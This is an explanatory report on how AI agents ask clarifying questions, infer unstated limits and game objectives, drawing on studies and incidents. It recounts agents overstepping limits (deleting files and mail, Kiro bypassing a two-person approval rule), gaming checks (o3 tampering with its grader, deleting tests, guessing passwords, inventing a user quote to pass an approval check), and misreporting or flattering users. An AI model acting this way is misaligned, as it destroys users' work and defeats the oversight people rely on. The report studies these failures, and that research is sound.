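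Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, only to write clarifying questions about reports of software problems. A separate agent received the answers and did the programming. Training rewarded questions that were specific to the problem, asked for missing information that a user could supply, and concerned the kinds of detail that most affect the agent's success. The researchers had identified those kinds of detail by comparing the agent's results on 700 reports with different information removed. Error messages appeared to matter most, although the estimates overlapped.

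| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three tasks out of 250, so their success rates were effectively equal, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. About a quarter of its questions were requests for error information, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. In a typical one, it asked for a screenshot of the faulty output, which anyone who has seen the fault can provide.

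TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls...* reports that, in everyday use, Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. Asking more on complex tasks makes sense because they usually leave more unspecified and waste more work when they go wrong. The figures don't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't.

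### Requests that arrive in pieces

In a chat, a model can guess what the user meant and let the user correct the draft. The draft can serve the same purpose as a question, but only if the model uses the correction well. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that models often fail to do this.

Researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One was a school maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight, then supplied the numbers one message at a time. Other tasks included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces than when it came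 all at once. Models that received all the pieces together in a list did almost as well as with the original, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones. The score of a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to fill in missing facts with assumptions and attempt a full answer too early, then build on that attempt when the real facts arrived. Splitting the prompt into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions.

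This makes a wrong guess more harmful. If the model first trims every paragraph and the employee then explains about her manager, she may get a compromise between the trimmed draft and the page she needs. She would probably have got that page if she had explained at the start. Repeating all the earlier messages at every turn recovered only 15% to 20% of the loss.

Newer models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy...* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Laban suspects the losses are worse in real use, because his simulated users never changed their minds. When a conversation has gone wrong, the team advises asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and starting a new chat from that summary.

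Training can apparently remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait to answer until they had enough information, using the answers they already gave when the instructions were complete as the target. It concludes that the failure is "largely closeable" this way. Since the models needed no better answers than their own, they must already have been able to do the tasks but lacked the habit of waiting.

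### What questions cost

Simulated users don't tire of questions, so in most of these experiments researchers can measure how much a question helps but must make up a penalty for the user's effort. Dai and colleagues deducted 0.02 points per turn, less than a fifth of the penalty for ranking the right task one place lower. With a penalty that small, a model should ask many questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalised messages by length instead. There was no penalty for assistant messages of up to 100 words or user messages of up to 50, and the penalty rose beyond those limits. The lower limit for users at least reflects that typing is more work than reading. But an employee who chose a four-word prompt to save three minutes of writing has already shown that she values her time more than either scheme assumes.

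Some questions bring no benefit. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, one method that asked questions was right 78% of the time, while a model that always answered immediately was right 79% of the time. After a penalty for asking, the method that asked questions scored 0.49 and the model that always answered scored 0.58. As CLARITI's developers allowed coding agents more questions, the agents' success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of the questions.

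Questions the user can't answer may be worse than asking nothing. Only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, and about the same share of GPT-5's, concerned something in the original report. A real user might know more or less than the report contains, but few people who report a bug could describe the order in which a program's internal components run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4% of tasks, barely more than when it asked no questions. They think the useless exchanges cluttered the agent's context. The essay writer described earlier couldn't answer a question about tone either, and two short drafts in different tones would have helped her more.

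A question also interrupts someone. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research on office work and computer use, which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. Waiting for an answer can also delay the agent's work. Suppose the employee sets an agent to work at six in the evening and goes home. If the agent asks at five past six how long the summary should be, it may sit idle until morning, and the report won't be ready when she arrives.

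Asking everything at the start would avoid that delay, but the Claude Sonnet models asked fewer and better questions because they had looked at the code first. An agent can get most of the benefit of both approaches by reading the files while the employee is still at her desk, then sending all its questions in one message. If another question comes up after she has left, the agent can finish the parts that don't depend on her answer, state what it assumed about the rest, and leave the mail unsent.

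## Limits the user never stated

The agent should leave the mail unsent because the employee asked only for a shorter report. She never told it not to send anything. She also never told it to keep the original file, leave her colleague's comments in place or stay out of her other folders. Anyone who asks for one change assumes everything else will stay the same.

People don't state these limits because the list would never end. The employee could name a dozen things the agent must not touch and still miss the one that matters. Naming even one would sound strange. If she wrote "Make this report shorter, and don't delete my calendar", a colleague would wonder why she was worried about the calendar. A chatbot that only writes text has few ways to break an unstated limit, but an agent with access to files and mail has many. (Side effects of a far more powerful system are part of the argument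 that a badly specified goal could make a superintelligence dangerous.)

### Scope and harm

The scope of a request is the set of actions the user authorises by making it, whether she states them or takes them for granted. When the employee asks an agent to shorten her report, she implicitly authorises it to open the file and save a new version, but not to send that version to anyone.

An AI agent can have access to something without having permission to use it. Traditional software sets precise limits with lists of who may do what, but an agent gets much of its authority from ordinary sentences. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) that an agent may be able to delete the files in a workspace without having permission to do so.

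They also separate exceeding scope from causing harm. In their example, a woman asks an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several conversations and deleted a few messages. The deleted messages were only promotions, so she has lost nothing, but the agent made a decision she had kept for herself. Harm can also come from an action within scope. If the employee tells an agent to send her manager a report with a wrong total that neither of them has noticed, the agent does what she authorised and the manager gets a wrong number.

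Zhang and colleagues argue that people who act on someone else's behalf have a basic duty to stay within the authority they were given, whatever the outcome. By that standard, the agent was wrong to delete even a few promotions. There is also a practical reason to object. The deletion was harmless because the agent happened to judge those messages correctly, and the woman now knows that it may act on its own judgement next time. If she were using the agent at work, she might also have to answer for what it did.

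### Three incidents

In November 2026, William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story as a warning. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Claude admitted the deletion before he noticed it and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. The report adds that Claude had found an error in a page reference but had not managed to correct the notes.

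*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) notes that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached his files. The cause could therefore be a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions broader than he intended. A misread instruction seems the least likely, because no sensible reading of "update the page numbers" includes deleting a syllabus. Claude called the deletion accidental and blamed its carelessness, though a model's explanation of its mistake is weak evidence of the cause. Claude probably understood what Baude wanted and made a mistake in carrying it out.

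In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an AI agent broke a limit she had stated. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It started deleting her mail anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. She said the same procedure had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the context, replacing earlier text with a shorter summary, and her instruction to wait was lost.

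If that account is right, the agent had lost the instruction rather than misunderstood it. After the compaction, it was in the same position as an agent whose user had never mentioned waiting. But a careful assistant would still hesitate to delete someone's mail in bulk without checking, so the agent may also have misjudged an unstated limit.

The largest of the three losses happened in September 2026. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar Pro article, describes a developer who used Claude Code on software for analysing stock options. He told it to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven recovery tasks went without problems, and the last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 directory junctions. A junction looks like a folder in Windows but points to a folder somewhere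 else, and these pointed to the developer's live work. Removing a junction does no damage, but deleting the files that appear inside it deletes the originals.

The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders when it cleared out the old copy. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. About 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 were live work. It then wrote to the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." The account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified it.

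This was a factual error. The agent had been told to leave the originals alone, and it thought it was clearing out the copy. Because it was wrong about what was on the developer's disk, a better understanding of his wishes would not have helped, but checking where each folder led would have.

Misjudging an unstated limit is a different kind of mistake. In one test scenario from Zhang and colleagues, based on a real case, a user wants to know why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply containing the user's sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. It had information about where it was posting and what the post contained, but failed to infer that permission to read the forum didn't include permission to publish there in the user's name.

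### What a user can stop or undo

Baude was at lunch, Yue had only her phone, and the developer had less than two minutes, so each had little chance to step in. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 publicly documented incidents and found that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between the points where a person is involved. Whoever sets up the agent decides how much that is, so the same model can fail in different ways on the same task. In some incidents, which the researchers call boundary violations, the agent did more than users understood they had delegated. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred in both closely supervised and highly autonomous systems, but failures took different forms depending on the level of autonomy, including how far they reached and whether anyone could reverse them.

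Some of the damage reached people who had never used the agent and so could not interrupt it. In 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Baude recovered his files because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. The developer kept his project's history in Git, a program that records changes to files, but that history was on the same computer and the agent deleted much of it. Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost their contents. Cross concludes that backups belong outside an agent's reach and that an agent should be able to change only the files its task requires. Making the developer's originals read-only would have protected them even from an agent that was wrong about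 where a folder led.

Such controls are too coarse to enforce every limit. In the earlier example of the customer's written statement, the employee wanted only the spelling corrected. An agent needs permission to edit the file to do that, and the same permission lets it change the delivery date. It still has to work out that the date is off limits.

### Measuring how often agents overstep

To test how well agents do this, Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and one or more specific actions outside the scope. An agent could always finish without taking those actions, but nothing technical prevented it from taking them. A simulated user answered questions but did not supervise the work.

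In 168 of the tasks, an ordinary pressure pushed the agent to overstep. For example, the request might be vague about how much it covered, an urgent item might sit beside the ones the user had asked about, or the permitted route might take more steps than a shortcut. In a situation similar to Yue's case, a large amount of material might bury an early detail that set the limit. In the other 118 tasks, a third party had planted malicious text.

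The researchers ran four models in three harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent), with low and high reasoning effort. Agents took an action outside the scope in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best combination of harness and reasoning effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. These figures include the tasks with malicious text, but the attacks don't explain the failures. In 87 pairs of closely matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under attack.

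Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They started from cases in which agents had already overstepped and gave every task a feature that invites overstepping, whereas many everyday requests have no such feature. On the other hand, they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they missed any other overstepping.

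The limits were sometimes debatable. In one task, a user asked an AI agent to send her performance dates to a booking agent. It sent the dates with the venues, cities and ticket tiers, plus a short memo. A human reviewer counted the extra details as out of scope, but the model that judged the runs did not. The two agreed on 97 of 100 runs, so such disputes had little effect on the overall rate.

Of the runs in which agents completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, so completion did not show that an agent had stayed within its scope. Agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the unauthorised action would cause direct harm. Across 91 pairs of tasks, each with a harmful and a harmless version, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs on the harmful versions and 20.8% on the harmless ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking only for damage would have missed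 more than a third of all runs in which an agent exceeded its scope.

More reasoning barely changed the average rate, which was 19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high effort. However, the rate rose in one model and fell in another.

| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
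| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30.0% |

Chance would not easily explain either the fall for GPT-5.6 Sol or the rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice a limit, but it may also lead it to find more things to do. In one run, a user asked Gemini, on high effort, for this quarter's target figure from a workspace. Gemini searched outside the workspace, opened a private finance file and kept exploring until it ran out of steps.

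### Does asking keep agents within scope?

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This correlation does not show that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. An obvious limit might lead an agent both to ask a question and to hold back, in which case it would have stayed within scope without asking. Zhang and colleagues found that the association remained after they adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the general subject of the task, but they did not adjust for how obvious the limit was in each task.

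Many of the questions also came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, the agent asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action. An agent might delete the messages and then ask whether the user wanted a summary. In another 63 runs, the agent asked all its questions before its first unauthorised action and overstepped anyway.

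Comparing models also gives the theory little support. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user more than five times as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash but overstepped almost as often, in 17.9% of runs across both effort levels, compared with 19.6% for Gemini. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking is useless.

A fairer test would require agents to ask in a random half of the runs, much as Vijayvargiya and colleagues required coding agents to ask about incomplete bug reports. It would also need real users, who may be away, change their minds, or agree because the agent made its proposal sound reasonable. The simulated user always replied, knew exactly which actions were forbidden and refused them every time.

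### What users report

AuthorizationBench covers only failures that its designers chose to test. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what bothers people who use agents. They collected 163,487 posts published in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and excluded complaints that the agent wasn't capable enough. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into a taxonomy of 23 types called MANDATE.

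| Group of failures | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | Does work outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Agrees with the user against the evidence |
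| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a check but misses its purpose |

Scope problems fall mainly in the fourth group. Work outside the task made up 7.5% of all reports, and consequential steps taken without asking made up 4.2%. Some users had set a limit by giving the agent a role. One wanted only recommendations on a document and found that the agent had begun rewriting it. The second group is larger, but it consists mostly of broken instructions and departures from agreed plans, where the user had said what they wanted. The second group's share of reports fell from about 31% to 21% over the 18 months, perhaps because models got better at following instructions and people gave them longer tasks that could go wrong in other ways.

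The posts cannot be used to measure how often agents fail. About 2.7% of them described a failure, but nobody knows how many tasks the writers had delegated. People are more likely to write about a deleted database than about an afternoon when everything worked. They also can't report a failure they never noticed. The language model that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified, because the researchers had set it to avoid false alarms. Most of the communities were about programming or running models at home, so the posts provide little evidence about cases like the employee and her report.

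A survey of 73 experienced users confirmed that the number of complaints on Reddit is a poor guide to what people encounter. Each participant read short scenarios for five types of failure and said whether they had experienced them. The types common on Reddit were no more likely to be common among the participants. Memory was also unreliable, since nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology before seeing the scenarios, but 13 of the 16 people who read a scenario about it said it had happened to them.

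Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The types they considered most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed), which is worrying for anyone who relies on users to catch mistakes. Bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without asking and giving other agents too much authority were all rated both serious and hard to notice.

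However, these ratings record what people expected to notice, and nobody tested whether they could spot a real failure. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Only five of 17 people had knowingly experienced an agent bypassing a security control, so most of the ratings for that type came from people imagining it. More of them may have experienced it without finding out.

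Baude and the developer learned of their losses quickly because the agents told them, but users can't count on that. One in ten of the Reddit reports described an agent that gave a false account of its actions, such as claiming to have updated a file it had left unchanged. After finding changes he hadn't asked for, one survey participant began to state the boundaries of each task and to check every change himself instead of trusting the agent's summary.

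### Agents that ask too often

Some users had the opposite complaint, that an agent kept asking for permission needlessly. Mittal and colleagues found 81 such reports, or 1.2% of the total, compared with 276 of agents that took a consequential step without asking. Again, the difference may reflect what people bother to post about. Survey participants rated the severity of needless questions at 1.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control.

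Each needless question takes little time, but the minutes add up. Too many questions can also make the important ones less effective. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people whose job is to check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny. If an agent asks the employee before opening each file, she may soon approve everything, including a deletion she would have refused if it had been the only question that day.

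Wang and colleagues argue that users need options between handing over a whole task and approving every step. The employee might let an agent read her files and edit copies freely, but require it to ask before deleting or sending anything. That rule would have given Baude a chance to save his syllabus. It might not have helped the developer, because his agent mistook what it was deleting for a test copy. The agent would have asked to delete a test copy, and he would probably have said yes.

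## When a model can tell what was meant and does something else

The agent that deleted the developer's live files had mistaken them for a test copy. A similar mistake doesn't explain what the model did in the employee's case. She asked for one page, and the model moved the other three pages into an appendix and reported the job done. If she asked the same model whether a manager with two minutes to read the result would be happy with it, it would probably answer no.

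Researchers call this specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the objective is a score that developers use to train or grade a model.

One of their examples is a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the program controlling the arm for getting the bottom face of the red block high off the ground. The program earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks.

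A coding agent can do something similar. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a fault in a program that comes with automatic tests. The agent might weaken the tests, or add code that gives the expected answers only in the tested cases. Every test then passes, but the program's users still run into the fault. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". Unlike the program that flipped the block, which had no information about stacking apart from its reward, a language model has learned a great deal about software and can explain why deleting a test does not fix the fault.

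### How training rewards the shortcut

Passing the tests is a proxy for a working program, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior passes them more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's real repairs pass the tests 30% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. At first the agent takes the shortcut in 1% of its attempts. In 10,000 attempts, 2,970 real repairs and 90 shortcuts pass, so shortcuts make up about 3% of the passes. If the agent then uses the shortcut as often as it appeared among the previous round's passes, the odds of the shortcut triple with each round of training. It accounts for about 8% of attempts after two rounds, 45% after four and 71% after five.

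Real training is less regular than this, but it pushes in the same direction. The tests don't measure what the agent knows about the programmer's wishes, so that knowledge doesn't enter the calculation. A model can therefore learn from one part of its training to describe what users want, and from another part to raise a score in ways those users would object to.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment that directly tested whether a model would act against what it believed people wanted. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of o3 to hold assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and this tendency grew during training.

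Krakovna and colleagues warned that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate shortcut that a weaker one would miss, so an error in the specification matters more as algorithms improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a case. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, and rewarded attempts that guessed one or got around the login some other way. Anthropic had looked for such flaws beforehand, but partly with older models that were not capable enough to find them.

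The habit carried over to tasks without the flaw. When Anthropic showed its models a login screen in other computer tasks, every model tried to guess the password in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted something more serious in about 20% of runs. A person would normally ask for the password. Anthropic then found that about half of its computer-use training environments rewarded hacking or made it possible, and it removed those environments from future training until it could improve them.

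### What o3 answered about its own plans

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates new AI models, reports that some models given programming and AI research tasks altered the code that scored them or found the answer against which theirs would be checked. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program. Its program returned the answer that the grader had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time.

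METR then asked o3 10 times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR contrasts this with the boat-racing program that went in circles, which had no general knowledge of what a race was for and so could not have known it was cheating. METR thinks o3 understands what users want but seems misaligned with their goals. Some people fear the same of a superintelligence.

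An answer the model gives afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pointed question about a plan prompts the model to look for a fault that may have played no part in producing the plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its behaviour had matched the user's intention. METR also suggests that models may treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

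METR added one or more sentences to the prompt for one task to make the intention clearer, and ran each version 20 times.

| What the added text told o3 | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

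With so few runs, chance could explain the differences from the original prompt's results. But o3 planned to hack in most runs even when the prompt ruled it out, so a missing instruction was not the main cause of the hacking.

This task was not typical. Across one large set of tasks, METR found reward hacking in only 0.7% of o3's runs. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in a second set, where the model could read the entire scoring program. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. But people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four adapted scenarios and also found that o3 cheated the most, often against instructions.

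### Tests that contradict the request

METR's tasks could be solved honestly, so someone had to read the results closely to tell a clever answer from a cheat. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written request. For example, they might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers but include a test that passes only if the program classifies 7 as not prime. They told models in the main prompt to follow the written request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had broken those instructions.

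The researchers made two versions of each task, one with a single expected answer changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing one. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases with a changed answer and 54% of cases with contradictory tests. The higher figure may include some honest confusion, because a single odd test could look like a correction to the request. Contradictory tests are harder to read that way. On 103 smaller, self-contained problems with one changed answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

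On the small problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in up to 92% of cases when the prompt was loose and in 1% when it was strict. Much of that cheating probably happened because it was unclear whether the tests or the request took priority. On the larger tasks, however, stricter wording lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

Some of the remaining cheating came from the experiment's design. The prompt told models to stop if a test was wrong, but the software kept reporting failures and asking for another attempt. When the researchers added a command that ended the task and called for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The command had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Developers can therefore prevent much of the cheating in some models by giving them an acceptable way to report failure.

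Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude models to look for cheating in the records of finished runs. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the small problems but only 42% to 65% on the large ones. In the invented example above, if a developer withheld the reward during training for every shortcut a monitor caught, the monitor would have to catch more than two-thirds of the shortcuts for honest repairs to earn more reward on average. METR adds that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them.

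### Misreading, habit or neither

A plausible excuse can make cheating hard to distinguish from a misunderstanding. One task asked Claude Opus 4.1 to stop a program from relying on outdated names for its settings, but an altered test required an outdated name to take precedence. The model wrote code that passed the test and said it was keeping the program compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

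*Why do models task game* investigates whether such behaviour is a crude habit, a mistaken attempt to do what the user wants, or something else. In one experiment, a model had to make a web page draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds. It was supposed to submit the work if it succeeded and undo its changes if it didn't. A script showed the model whether the chart still looked right. The automatic check that would normally block a bad version was out of service, and the model could read that this was the case.

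In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted early on that the chart's appearance should stay the same, and it twice undid changes that spoiled it. Much later, it noted in its reasoning that the check was missing and that the instructions did not explicitly require identical output. It submitted a fast chart that looked wrong and did not mention this in its description of the work. This happened in only two of 77 runs. But the researchers found that the model's beliefs about oversight affected whether it cheated, which a crude habit would not explain.

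Sincere misreading doesn't explain all of this behaviour either. Some models ignored explicit instructions to undo their work, or kept improving it after learning that no further improvement was needed. In other runs, DeepSeek's reasoning contained rough estimates that made a failed attempt look like a possible success. A model that reaches that conclusion may not recognise, when it reports back, that it is failing the user.

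### How common the behaviour is in 2026

Newer models still reward hack, and how often they do depends heavily on the test. On impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%, according to *Section 4a*, an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card. An instruction not to hack lowered the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20% for Mythos Preview.

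Few everyday tasks are impossible, and Anthropic reported much lower rates of cheating from the training of Mythos 5.1. On a large group of coding tasks, the model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Unsuccessful tries were far more common. Anthropic flagged recent models for trying to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly 20% to 28% of attempts, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. Another Claude model counted the cases, so these figures leave out any cheating it failed to recognise. On new computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15% of the time.

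OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also reports that Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of over 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes some of OpenAI's evidence, partly because Astra may recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning could flag Astra less often than Sol even if Astra behaved no better.

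Rogero collects evidence from outside the two companies. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. The coding-tool company Cursor reported that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on another benchmark came from retrieving a known solution. Retrieval ruins a test of skill, but a programmer who only wants a bug fixed would be glad if the agent found a published solution. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

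The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from the research organisation Transluce, which searched records of real coding sessions for agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. According to Rogero, both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case.

### Flattery as a way to score well

A system can also game a human judge. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned from people's ratings of its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object.

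A language model can often get a good rating most easily by agreeing with the user or praising her work, which researchers call sycophancy. In the reward model described earlier, a reply that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of comparisons. If raters choose a flattering reply over an equally accurate plain one that often, the reward model learns to give flattery an extra point, and further training makes the language model more flattering. This can happen even if raters don't want flattery in general and don't notice that they are rewarding it.

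OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company promised changes to training and system prompts. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). A rating collected straight after an answer can't show whether the user later regrets following it.

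Ratings can also teach a model a habit that nobody likes or dislikes very much. Rogero recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several later models kept bringing them up.

Neither episode shows that the model could tell its answers were bad for the user. A later test by Anthropic comes closer. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. But the model was following a developer's instruction in that test, not seeking a user's approval.

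### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Training that rewards a model for cheating on tests may make it less trustworthy in general. A study Anthropic published in November 2025 supports this. As Rogero summarises it, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked such a model only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

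Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, worked better. The researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. One explanation is that permission lets the model hack while still following instructions, so it is no longer rewarded for disregarding the developer's wishes. However, Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why the method works. Later work has found gaps in the method, and the Anthropic team recommends it only as one safeguard among several.

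If permission to take the shortcut reduces the wider misbehaviour, gaming a test does not by itself make a model deceptive. The effect depends on how the training presents the shortcut, and one company's experiment is not enough to establish how often ordinary training presents it in the harmful way.

Evidence from released models suggests that such behavior spreads less widely. One model's password guessing carried over to new computer tasks, as described above, but Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception when it monitored its own staff's use of that model. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, the model did get around a restriction to finish a user's task. In one case, it invented a quotation from the user to pass a check that required her approval for a deletion. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent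 incidents, so its monitoring may have missed others.

*Why do models task game* compares many models and reports that those that cheated more as agents also tended to make up answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a program that doesn't exist. This could reflect a general tendency to bluff, or it could reflect developers' priorities, since a company that neglects one problem may neglect the other. The researchers call the evidence weak.

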